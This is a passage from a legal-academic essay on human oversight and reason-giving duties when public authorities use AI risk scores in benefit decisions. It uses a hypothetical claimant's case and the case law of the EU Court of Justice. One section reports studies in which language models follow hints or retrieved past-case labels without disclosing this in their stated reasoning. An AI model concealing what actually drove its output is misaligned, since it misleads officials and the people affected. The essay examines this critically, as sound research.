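The research indicates that oversight works in some conditions and fails in others. It does not justify the strongest version of Green's claim, since Green himself treats Allegheny as an exception and the Dutch experiments found no special deference to algorithms. These mixed results are a good reason to demand proof from each authority that its oversight works, but not to assume failure everywhere. A human decision-maker is also worth keeping for a reason unrelated to error rates, which is that Ms A can explain a late declaration to an official, who can take account of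 it in ways that the designers of a points model did not foresee.

Requiring evidence before use seems to be the stronger half of the proposal. Public approval might stop some bad systems, but a council or parliament under pressure to reduce benefit fraud could also readily approve one. A test of whether officials notice when the system has flagged someone wrongly would help that council or parliament, a court and the office using the system.

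### Can better arrangements rescue oversight?

The most common reply to Green is that authorities should train reviewers and give them better interfaces. Studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, so lighter workloads should help. There is weaker evidence that warning people about over-reliance helps. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic system might discriminate, but they still followed it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Training in how to establish an overpayment from payslips would probably help Ms A more than a course on automation bias.

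Another option is to require two reviewers, as the AI Act already does for most remote biometric identification. If one official catches 10 per cent of 400 wrong flags, 360 remain. A second official who is equally good and works independently catches another 36, leaving 324. If the second relies on the first one's signature, that gain may disappear. Adding a second reviewer makes sense where both are fairly good and make different mistakes, but it is an expensive way to improve a review in which nobody opens the payroll records.

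Random audits look more promising because they produce the missing error rates. If the office had stopped 460 payments, 360 of them wrongly, an auditor who checked a random 50 of those files against payroll would expect to find about 39 errors. The office could then no longer defend the procedure by citing its override rate. The auditor should also sample files that officials cleared, or the office will not learn how many overpaid people it missed. Audits may also improve the reviews, since research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that being accountable to others reduces automation bias. But audits do little for people whose payments have already stopped, unless the office reopens every similar case.

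Johann Laux goes further in work published in 2023, proposing "institutionalised distrust". He borrows the idea from democratic constitutions, which limit office-holders' powers and make them justify what they do rather than relying on them to be wise or honest. Overseers of AI would likewise work under limited mandates, decide important matters collectively and answer to someone outside the office. The appeal of this structure is that it takes account of reviewers' bias as well as their fatigue. However, support for the proposal so far comes mainly from political theory, and an outside body can become a formality, just as a signature can.

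These replies are compatible with Green's proposal. An office that had trained its staff, cut their caseload and arranged audits would be much better able to show that its oversight works. But its evidence would have to come from the audits, because training certificates would prove only that the training took place.

### Why compliance with Article 14 is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test oversight. An auditor can use a checklist that asks, for example, whether overseers have been warned about their tendency to trust outputs too much, whether they are adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can have overseers work with the system for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

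Checklists take little effort, but the professionals who used the discriminatory system in the Joint Research Centre's study would have passed the item on awareness. Experiments test more directly whether oversight corrects errors, but they need people who know how to run them, and the results may not carry over to another office. It is also unclear how often to repeat them as staff and software change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where it leaves doubt.

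Article 14 itself causes some of the difficulty. It uses psychological terms that are hard to measure, such as remaining "aware" of automation bias. It also aims to protect fundamental rights, but definitions of fairness conflict, so a list that meets one definition may fail another. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an authority could later defend almost any arrangement as the best available.

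Ms A's office could still test its officials against payroll records. It could give each official 50 old flags whose outcomes it already knew, 40 wrong and 10 right, mixed into the ordinary queue so that nobody took special care over them. An official who reversed four of the 40 wrong flags would be correcting errors at the rate that leaves 360 errors among 500 flags.

Even this test would not show whether a poor result was the supplier's fault or the office's. A screen might get excellent results when the supplier tests it on volunteers who have an afternoon for a dozen files, but fail in an office that allows three minutes a file. To identify the cause, someone would have to vary the screen and the workload separately. Article 14 also sets no pass mark, so neither the supplier nor the office can tell from its text whether catching 30 of the 40 wrong flags would be enough.

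## What reasons must the authority give?

Ms A has learned by letter that her benefit has stopped, and she has a deadline for appealing. She cannot see how long the official spent on her file or which documents they opened. To decide whether an appeal is worth bringing, she needs the statement of reasons, which is the authority's account of the facts and law on which it based its decision.

### Where the duty comes from

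The duty to give reasons has three sources in EU law. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to give reasons for their legal acts, from general regulations to decisions about one company. Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter gives individuals a right to reasons from EU bodies, and Fink (2021), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice*, notes that a breach may entitle the person to compensation. National authorities owe the same duty under the general principle of good administration when they implement EU law, as the Court of Justice confirmed in the visa case *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020).

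That principle may not apply to the suspension of a purely national benefit, so Ms A might have to rely on national law, which usually requires much the same but with exceptions. In Germany, section 35 of Book X of the Social Code requires a benefits office to give the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. The office may omit these grounds if it uses automatic equipment and the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons, although the recipient can still demand them within a year. This exception may suit an undisputed annual recalculation, but an office could hardly use it to stop someone's income on disputed facts.

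### What the Court of Justice requires

In *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011), the Court held that reasons must be clear and unequivocal, so that a court can review whether the decision is lawful and the person has enough information to tell whether it may contain an error and to challenge it if so. Fink and Gentile (2023), in *Article 41*, therefore see the duty as a means of access to justice as well as a form of transparency.

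The letter may need to contain more detail for Ms A to decide whether to appeal than for a court to review the decision. A judge can order the office to produce its file, but Ms A has to decide before any judge is involved. A well-kept file therefore does little to justify an uninformative letter.

An authority need not discuss every fact and argument. How much detail it must give depends on the content of the decision, the nature of the reasons and the recipient's interest in an explanation. A short letter may be enough for someone who took part in the procedure and already knows what the dispute is about. Someone who has submitted evidence can expect an answer to it. In *Elf Aquitaine*, the Commission held a parent company liable for its subsidiary's part in a cartel, despite the company's evidence that it did not control the subsidiary. The Court annulled the decision against the parent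 because the Commission had not properly explained why it rejected that evidence.

The reasons required also depend on how serious the decision is. In *PI v Landespolizeidirektion Tirol* (2019), Austrian police had closed a massage studio on the spot because they suspected unlicensed prostitution. The Court held that national law could not allow such a closure without requiring written reasons in fact and in law. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt conclude from this judgment that harsher consequences call for more specific reasons (*Citizens' Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration*). Stopping income support immediately is at least as harsh as closing a business.

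Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt also distinguish kinds of AI output, and the kind affects how an authority can use the output in a letter giving reasons. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency is developing a system that uses ships' tracking signals to work out whether they are mining sand. The agency can cite the times and positions, and the shipowner can compare them with the ship's log. Another of the agency's systems classifies habitats from aerial and satellite images. This classification is a professional assessment, so a landowner would need to know which features led to it. Other systems estimate a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment or the likelihood of fraud. The recipient has nothing to compare such an estimate with, and an authority that wants to act against the recipient will normally have to find its facts elsewhere.

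### Reasons depend on a careful examination

An authority cannot give adequate reasons for an assessment that nobody made. The Court of Justice connected the duty to give reasons with the assessment itself in *Technische Universität München* (1991). The university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Commission refused the exemption on the advice of a group of experts.

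The Court held that procedural guarantees matter even more where an authority has room for judgement. These guarantees include the authority's duties to examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person, and give adequate reasons. The Commission had failed on all three. It had always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information, yet nothing showed that the group's members had the scientific knowledge to compare the instruments or had consulted anyone who did.

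The judgment's reasoning about experts can easily be applied to a model. If a benefits office always follows the score, a court can ask what qualifies the model to answer the question before the office. Four out of five flags from the model in Ms A's case are wrong, so it is not fit to establish an overpayment. The judgment concerned a complex technical assessment, whereas the office only has to compare earnings with declarations. That difference does not help the office much, because it has less excuse for not checking a fact that is easy to check.

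### Reasons that come from another body

*R.N.N.S. and K.A.* concerned an official who could not explain a refusal because the grounds for it came from another country. An Egyptian and a Syrian national had applied to the Netherlands for short-stay visas to visit relatives. Hungary and Germany objected, and the Dutch minister refused the visas on a standard form with eleven boxes. An official had ticked the sixth, which covered threats to public order, internal security, public health or a Member State's international relations. The applicants could not tell from the form which of these threats they were supposed to pose, which country had objected, or why.

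According to *Judgment in Joined Cases C-225/19 and C-226/19* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its own ruling, a state that refuses a visa because another state objected must name that state and the specific ground for refusal. Where appropriate, it must also give the essence of the reasons for the objection. Using the printed form did not excuse a state from giving these details, because the form had a space for remarks. Courthouse News quotes the Court as saying that people must be able to defend their rights "in the best possible conditions".

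The Court limited what the applicants could do with these reasons. Dutch courts may check that the authorities followed the consultation procedure and that the objection concerned the right person, but only the courts of the objecting state may decide whether the objection was justified. The refusal must therefore also identify an authority that can tell the applicant about remedies in that state. Frasca observes in a commentary on the case that the ruling strengthens the duty to give reasons but makes the remedy more complicated.

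A score that the benefits office buys from a supplier or receives from the tax administration is much like the Hungarian objection. It comes from outside, the official may be unable to explain it, and a form can reduce it to a ticked box. By the same reasoning, the office should tell Ms A who produced the score, what it is supposed to measure and, in essence, why hers was high. The division of labour between courts carries over less well. The Egyptian applicant could, at least in principle, go to a court in the objecting state. No separate court reviews a supplier's model, so the office itself has to defend any score it relies on.

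### Adding reasons later

EU bodies must in principle give their reasons together with the decision. They may elaborate on those reasons later, but *Elf Aquitaine* confirms that they cannot supply missing reasons in court. *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* allows national authorities slightly more freedom, since they may give the reasons either in the decision or on request. National procedural law can be more lenient still. German authorities may supply missing reasons until proceedings end in the last court that examines the facts.

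A court can more safely accept late reasons when the official had them at the time and failed to write them down. Suppose instead that the official suspended Ms A's benefit in June because of the score, and first opened the payroll records in November to prepare for the hearing. The records might well show an overpayment, and the office could then take a new decision on that basis, but they cannot have been the reason for the June decision. If a court accepts them as that reason, officials have much less incentive to check the records before suspending a benefit. Dated entries in the file are therefore important, because they are often the only way to tell whether the official had a reason at the time of the decision or found it afterwards.

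### Do these standards work when a system informed the decision?

In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck (2022) examined whether the duty to give reasons can still serve its purpose when EU bodies rely on AI systems. They concluded that the duty was a useful starting point but left several matters unclear, and that neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps.

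Fink's article of the previous year identifies two difficulties. A system may be so complex that nobody can tell which variables determined its output. An official may also be subject to automation bias. In either case, the justification amounts to "because the machine said so". Fink and Gentile give the example of a traveller refused entry because a system classified them as a security risk, for reasons the border officer does not understand. They are clear that this justification fails under Article 41.

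It is less clear what reasons would be sufficient. Fink asks how deep the reasons must go and what that implies for the system's design, and would prefer to settle this through legislation rather than litigation. She also suggests that authorities could be required to explain how they considered other available information and alternative outcomes. This seems a good proposal, because an official who looked only at the score would have no such explanation to give.

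The opposing view is that administrative law already sets the right standard for giving reasons and should apply it to every decision in the same way. Nobody expects officials to explain a decision by describing their neural activity or training. The recipient needs a justification that connects the facts to a legal rule, which a description of a model's mathematics does not provide. On this view, a special standard for machines is unnecessary and might even be lower than the existing one.

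This is convincing where the official has established the grounds independently. If payroll records and the statute justify the suspension, the model's weights have no bearing on whether Ms A was entitled to the money. But a score that the office uses as evidence is more like a breathalyser reading. A driver cannot ask how the police officer's brain works, but can ask whether the breathalyser was calibrated. The existing standard also assumes that the written reasons are the ones behind the decision. An official can now ask a language model to draft plausible legal reasons for whichever outcome the score suggested, and the resulting letter might pass the test in *Elf Aquitaine* although nobody made the assessment it describes.

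Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt take a position between the two. They think the Court of Justice may derive a minimum content for explanations from existing law. They rely largely on its ruling in *Ligue des droits humains* that passengers must be able to understand how the screening criteria and program work. An explanation would then cover the types of personal data processed, the output, the functioning of the system, its criteria, the decisive legal considerations, possible counterarguments and the available remedies. The Court has not ruled on this, and they acknowledge that it might hesitate to require so much for systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Their list seems right where a score served as evidence, but it is probably too long for a letter based on payroll records, because the recipient could miss the point that matters.

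### Article 86 of the AI Act

The legislature has since filled part of the gap with Article 86, although people cannot use it in practice until December 2027. The text on the European Commission's website sets three conditions for obtaining an explanation from the deployer:

- The deployer has taken a decision about the person on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly.
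- The person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The third condition depends on the person's own view, so Ms A would not have to prove a violation to get the information she needs to look for one. An official's involvement does not defeat the right, because the provision omits the word "solely", which limits Article 22 of the GDPR. If the score only selected the file and the official then established an overpayment from other evidence, the wording suggests that the office did not decide "on the basis of" the output, but this remains uncertain.

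One category in Annex III, the systems under point 2, is exempt. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, describes these as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. EU law, or national law that complies with it, may also create exceptions and restrictions.

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Ms A could learn whether the score triggered a check, counted as evidence or determined the outcome. Article 86 does not mention data, factors or weights. According to recital 171, however, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, likewise insists in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the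 explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. If the score counted against Ms A, it is hard to see how she could challenge it without knowing at least the main factors. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer, which could be a problem for someone with a month to appeal.

Finally, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. For fully automated decisions, the GDPR gives access to meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reports that opinion has shifted towards reading a right to explanation into that provision. Article 86 will therefore probably be used mainly for AI-assisted decisions. The general duty to give reasons should not displace it entirely, because an authority can state the main elements of a decision without mentioning that it used an AI system. Rights under purely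 national law are unaffected, since Article 86 gives way only to other EU law.

### The French rules

France has had a more detailed rule since 2016. Under Article L. 311-3-1 of its code on relations between the public and the administration, an individual decision based on algorithmic processing must carry an explicit notice. data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, a government guide, says the notice must state the responsible authority, the purpose of the processing and the right to learn more. The rule also covers tools other than AI. According to the guide, an Excel spreadsheet counts as algorithmic processing, and a scoring grid on paper can too.

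The authority must then explain, on request, how it applied the processing to the person. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) lists four items that the authority must provide in an intelligible form, unless this would reveal legally protected secrets. The authority would have only short answers to give in the version of Ms A's case where the official suspended her benefit on the score alone.

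| What the authority must provide | Answer for Ms A |
|---|---|
| How far and in what way the processing contributed to the decision | The score was the only ground for suspension |
| The data processed and their sources | Dates of income declarations, addresses and household type, from the office's own records |
| The parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person | Baseline 20, late declaration 22, two changes of address 18, single-parent household 15 |
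| The operations carried out | The model added the points, and the software compared the total of 75 with the cut-off of 70 |

This goes well beyond the wording of Article 86. Ms A would see at once that her household type had put her over the cut-off. But the procedure is slow. If the authority does not answer within a month, the request counts as refused, and the person then has two months to go to the commission on access to administrative documents.

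The sanction for omitting the notice also depends on how far the decision is automated. Etalab (2020), then the French government's open-data unit, told authorities that fully automated decisions without the notice would be void from 1 July 2020. The law sets no such consequence for AI-assisted decisions, and French courts have rarely imposed one. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) examined 163 judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 that mentioned Article L. 311-3-1. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands to repay them. The argument that the notice was missing succeeded only once, before the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise in December 2022, although dozens of the claimants won on other grounds.

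The courts usually answered that an algorithm may have selected the claimant for a check, but a sworn official then investigated and made the decision. That distinction is defensible where the official really established the overpayment, and it matches the likely reading of Article 86. Some of the other answers are harder to defend. In five judgments, the courts faulted claimants for failing to prove that the authority had used an algorithm, which the notice should have told them. In another 37, they treated the notice as a formality whose absence could not make the decision unlawful. Ducros and colleagues reply that a missing notice keeps people from learning the rules behind a decision, so courts could treat it as a failure to give reasons.

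One lawyer represented the claimants in about 90 per cent of these cases, so the sample is better evidence of how courts respond to a particular argument than of how often authorities omit the notice. In 2023 the researchers also tested French information rights by asking about 14 algorithms in the public and private sectors. Six bodies gave substantive replies, and only one of them, the public employment service, disclosed anything. It sent the source code of a tool for prioritising jobseekers' emails.

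Even with the source code, Ms A would not know the reasons for the decision in her case. The French family benefits fund, CNAF, published the code of its current risk-scoring algorithm on 15 January 2026, during a legal challenge before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net, one of the claimant organisations, welcomed the release but called transparency alone insufficient in its statement *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The code may help experts test the algorithm for discrimination, but a benefit recipient would still need to know what data the fund had entered about them and what an official did with the result.

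### Two letters to Ms A

The benefits office could write to Ms A as follows.

> We have suspended your income support from 1 July. Our system gave your file a risk score of 75. We suspend payments when the score is 70 or more. You may appeal within one month.

The letter is clear and may be honest, but it fails the test in *Elf Aquitaine*. For the second letter, suppose the official examined the file and found that Ms A had earned more than she declared. The statute is invented.

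> We have suspended your income support from 1 July. Your employer's payroll records show earnings of €1,700 a month in March, April and May. You declared €700 a month. Under section 12 of the Income Support Act, we pay €600 a month, less half of any monthly earnings above €400. On earnings of €1,700 the deduction is €650, so no benefit was due. We paid you €450 for each of these months. A risk-scoring system selected your file for checking. I did not use the score as evidence of your earnings. On 12 June you told me that the higher earnings came from extra shifts, which will end in September. Your employer confirmed this. I considered reducing your benefit instead, but at your present earnings there is nothing left to pay. I have suspended your benefit rather than ended it, so that payments can resume when your earnings fall. We will hear from you before we decide, separately, whether to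 recover the €1,350 we overpaid. You may appeal within one month.

The first letter contains no fact about Ms A's earnings. If it changed the score, the office could send the same letter to any of the 400 people on the list whom it had paid correctly. The second letter gives her figures that she can compare with her payslips. She might find, for example, that the records include another employee's shifts.

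The office chose the cut-off of 70 in the first letter, and Ms A cannot tell from it what the law allows. She can use the rule in the second letter to redo the calculation, and a court could quickly check it too. If she had really earned €1,500 a month, the deduction would have been €550, she would have been entitled to €50, and the suspension would have been wrong.

The first letter describes only the system's role. The second includes a sentence telling her that a system scored her and what the office used the score for, so she can ask for her data or object to the way the office selects people. EU law may not strictly require that sentence when the score only selected the file, but it is sensible to include it if it is true. If the office pasted it into every letter, including those where the official had opened only the score page, the logs could show that it was false.

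Only the second letter contains the official's own assessment. In it, the official responds to the explanation Ms A gave by telephone, as *Elf Aquitaine* would require, and considers the milder alternative of a reduced payment, as Fink proposes. An office can put the statutory rule and the arithmetic into a template, but not this assessment, because someone must first speak to Ms A and think about what she said.

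## Can a model's output be turned into legal reasons?

An official who wants to justify suspending Ms A's benefit could use the software to find out what produced her score of 75. It would list her late declaration, two changes of address and single-parent household. That list would accurately explain the score, but it would not be a statement of reasons, because it doesn't connect any fact about her to a rule that allows the office to stop paying.

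In fixed-rule software, the steps that produce a result can also justify it legally. If a program correctly applies the statutory deduction for earnings, a readable printout of its steps comes close to a statement of reasons. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) warn in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* that even then, non-experts may not understand rules written in a formal language. A learned model relies instead on correlations in old case files. It might, for example, associate having moved twice with a lower benefit, but no statute reduces a benefit on that ground, so even a clear description of the correlation would not provide a legal reason.

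### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution is a type of model explanation that divides a score among the inputs. One widely used method, SHAP, relies on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a game among its players. To apply it to a score, one adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score changes when each is added, and averages the changes over every possible order. In words and symbols, the formula that Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* is:

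φᵢ = the sum, over every set S of features that leaves out i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S count. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Ms A's case has three features, so there are four possible sets S for her late declaration.

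| Features already counted | Score without late declaration | Score with it | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 42 | 22 | 1/3 |
| Two changes of address | 38 | 60 | 22 | 1/6 |
| Single-parent household | 35 | 57 | 22 | 1/6 |
| Both | 53 | 75 | 22 | 1/3 |

The difference is always 22 and the weights add up to 1, so the Shapley value is 22. The same calculation gives 18 for the changes of address and 15 for the household. The three values add up to 55 points, which is her score of 75 minus the baseline of 20. For a purely additive score, the method therefore only returns the points that the model already assigns.

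Now suppose a different model adds nothing for either a late declaration or two changes of address alone, but adds 20 points when they occur together. In half of all orders the late declaration comes first and adds 0, and in the other half it comes second and adds 20. Its Shapley value is therefore 10, and so is that of the changes of address, because the method treats the two features alike. But declaring on time would have lowered her score by all 20 points. A letter that reported "late declaration: 10 points" would be mathematically correct but would probably mislead her.

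The result also depends on how a missing feature is represented. The baseline of 20 describes a recipient with none of the three factors, but SHAP usually fills in missing features from a sample of other people. If one in five people in that sample were single parents, Ms A's household would contribute 12 points instead of 15, and the other 3 would move into the baseline. If everyone in the sample were a single parent, her household would contribute nothing, although the model would still add 15 points for it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline. An office could therefore remove an embarrassing factor from its explanations without changing the model or entering false data.

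### Unstable and conflicting explanations

The exact calculation needs four comparisons per feature when there are three features, and more than 500 million per feature when there are 30. The software therefore usually works from samples, so two runs can give different results for the same person and the same model.

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each case to measure how much this matters. On a large credit dataset, with a neural network, the most important feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. The problem is therefore serious for some systems and minor for others, and an office can check its own system by repeating the calculation. An office that doesn't check could give Ms A two different main factors for the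 same score if she asked twice.

Different explanation methods can also give conflicting results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan under one method and against refusing it under another. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of responses showed that people either resolved such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

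*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) partly defends the methods on the ground that they often compute different quantities, so a conflict between two of them does not prove that either is wrong. This is a fair point in engineering, but an authority that quoted one of these quantities as its reason would still have to explain why that quantity mattered in law, and benefits legislation provides no basis for choosing among them.

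Even a stable explanation may be legally irrelevant. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines methods that explain predictions of European Court of Human Rights judgments by picking out passages from case texts. The experts disagreed with the methods' selections. A passage can help predict a judgment because it tends to appear in successful cases, even if a court could not base its decision on it.

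### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Ms A's flag has three such explanations, because removing any one of her features takes her score below 70. All three are correct, so there is no single reason for the flag. An office that reports only one might naturally choose the late declaration, which sounds like her fault, over her household type, which might prompt a discrimination claim.

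Since none of the three answers shows an overpayment, a more useful counterfactual would change the facts that matter under the statute instead of the model's inputs. From "If you had earned what you declared, we would have continued to pay you", she can learn which fact to dispute and which rule makes it matter.

Legal rules can produce the opposite difficulty, because several grounds may each be enough for refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States but has too many assets and already owns a suitable home. A language model correctly explained that the family's assets were above the limit. But if the family reduced them and applied again, the authority would still refuse because of the home.

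The study converted parts of seven rule systems into code, three for US benefits and student aid and four for computer access. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several grounds, fixing only one would almost never have changed the result. Twenty language models then wrote explanations. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true ground in such cases, 37 per cent left out other grounds the applicant would also need to fix to succeed. The strongest commercial models did much better, and asking for every ground helped the weaker ones. An authority should take the complete list of grounds from the rules themselves, because checking that each stated ground is true will not reveal a missing one.

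### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

An explanation could still be useful inside the office if it helped officials notice bad scores. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant test, which took place in a public employment service in the EU between October 2019 and June 2020. In the test, 156 counsellors received a model's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors at three job centres also saw six features selected by SHAP, while those at three other centres did not.

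The model linked a college education to higher risk, whereas the counsellors tended to think it lowered the risk. In cases the model rated high-risk, explanations that displayed a college education were associated with a further drop of about 10 percentage points in the accuracy of the final assessment. The researchers think the display drew attention to the disagreement and away from other facts. With only six centres, differences between them could explain some of the result. In another setting, the counsellors might have been right, and the same conflict might have helped them.

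Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied three professional fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The analysts reviewed 500 online purchases under each condition. With the risk score alone, they were right 82 per cent of the time and took 51 seconds on average. When they also saw explanations from one of three methods, their accuracy was between 81 and 83 per cent and their average time rose to between 58 and 67 seconds, but they felt more confident. Explanations made of randomly chosen features worked about as well as those from the three methods. The sample was small, and the analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the times.

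Fluent text does not necessarily help people more than a list of features. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. Explanations written by a language model led people to follow its predictions more often without making them significantly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions.

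Some evidence, however, suggests that explanations can help people correct an AI's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues used logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 per cent of its errors, while people who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5 per cent. Explanations brought no such benefit on visual puzzles. Each condition had only 20 participants, but the difference between the tasks makes sense. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can find the faulty step. The components of Ms A's score contain nothing an official could use to check whether she was overpaid. A calculation from her payslips would allow that check, and might help a reviewer as the logic explanations did.

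### Language models that draft decisions

A language model can draft a plausible letter for either outcome, so an official who adopts its draft needs to know whether the stated grounds produced the proposed outcome. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term post-hoc rationalisation for cases where a model first reaches an answer and then generates an explanation for it.

Researchers often test for this by putting a hint into the prompt. In a benefits office, the hint could be a score of 75 at the top of the file. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys earlier work, including experiments published in 2023 and 2025 which found that models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Later work found that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, though a 2026 study found that models often continue to write reasoning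 long after settling on an answer. These findings suggest that a draft would be more reliable about a calculation with many steps than about whether Ms A had a good excuse for declaring late.

Past decisions can have a similar influence. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models written rules, a borderline request and three very similar past cases. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund six times out of six when the past cases were labelled "deny", and granted it six times out of six when the same cases were labelled "approve". A sampled reason for granting it cited the rule on advertised amenities, and someone reading that reason would not suspect that the labels had changed the outcome.

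Across 65 borderline requests, changing the labels on past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised this model's approvals by 39.1 percentage points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29.1 points. The researchers detected no such effect in the largest models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the facts of past cases shifted the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models even without labels. The study did not measure how often the stated reasons mentioned the past cases, so it shows that the labels influenced some models, but not how often those models concealed that influence.

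Following past decisions can be legitimate, since an authority should treat similar cases alike. But consistency is then one of the reasons for the decision, and the letter should state it so that Ms A can argue that her case is different or that the earlier decisions were wrong. When the researchers reversed all the outcomes in a store of past cases, DeepSeek's approvals moved by 24.9 points towards the reversed outcomes.

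Invented law is easier to detect than a real provision that fits the facts but had no influence on the outcome, because an official can look up a provision to see whether it exists. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal body, reports that they tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions.

An office can run better tests by giving the model an altered file. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes altering the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that reasoning. In Ms A's case, the office could replace the payroll figures with the earnings she declared. If the original draft relied on the payroll figures, the new one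 should not find an overpayment. The office could then restore the figures and lower the score from 75 to 30, which should not change the original finding. It would have to repeat each run several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Must the model be interpretable?

One response to these difficulties is to allow only interpretable models where rights are at stake. Ms A's points model shows the advantages. Anyone can add up the score, no sampling error affects the explanation, and a court can see the 15 points for single parents. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often outperform simpler ones. An authority that relies on this objection should have to prove it with its own data, since a small gain in accuracy would not justify a score that nobody can check.

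More seriously, interpretability doesn't make a score a legal reason. The office can explain every point of Ms A's score of 75, but four out of five of its flags are still wrong. Interpretable models make it easier to find such defects, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they cannot replace evidence of an overpayment.

Others would accept opaque models because human motives are opaque too. *Judge AI* (2026) supports the premise. It compares a GPT model with judges and students from earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn, who varied how sympathetic a defendant was. None of the written reasons it compares mentioned sympathy, although sympathy had apparently influenced the judges. Three judges gave reasons that pointed to the opposite decision from the one they had made.

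This is a good argument against trusting officials' reasons merely because a person wrote them, but it does little to justify accepting a model's output in place of reasons. The law requires officials to give grounds that the person affected can dispute, not a full account of their motives, and an unexplained score provides no such grounds. A shared model also repeats the same mistake in every office that uses it. One advantage of models is that an office can rerun one with a single fact changed, whereas a judge who has already decided a case cannot reconsider it unaffected by that decision.

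The remaining position treats the output as a lead and requires an official to find independent reasons. This works well in Ms A's case, because payroll records can settle whether she was overpaid. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns US law, similarly calls for procedures that force officials to use their own judgement. It also recommends that agencies record how they set parameters that involve value judgements, such as the error rate they tolerate. In Ms A's case, that would include how the office chose 70 as the cut-off.

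This position has two difficulties. First, an official who knows the score may look for facts that fit it and stop when they find one, so the reasons are not really independent of the score. Second, some scores predict something no file can confirm, such as long-term unemployment. An authority that refuses support because of such a prediction is using the score as evidence and must defend the model as evidence. For questions about past facts, however, requiring independent reasons is the best of the three positions, and it is compatible with preferring interpretable models.

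### A record made at the time

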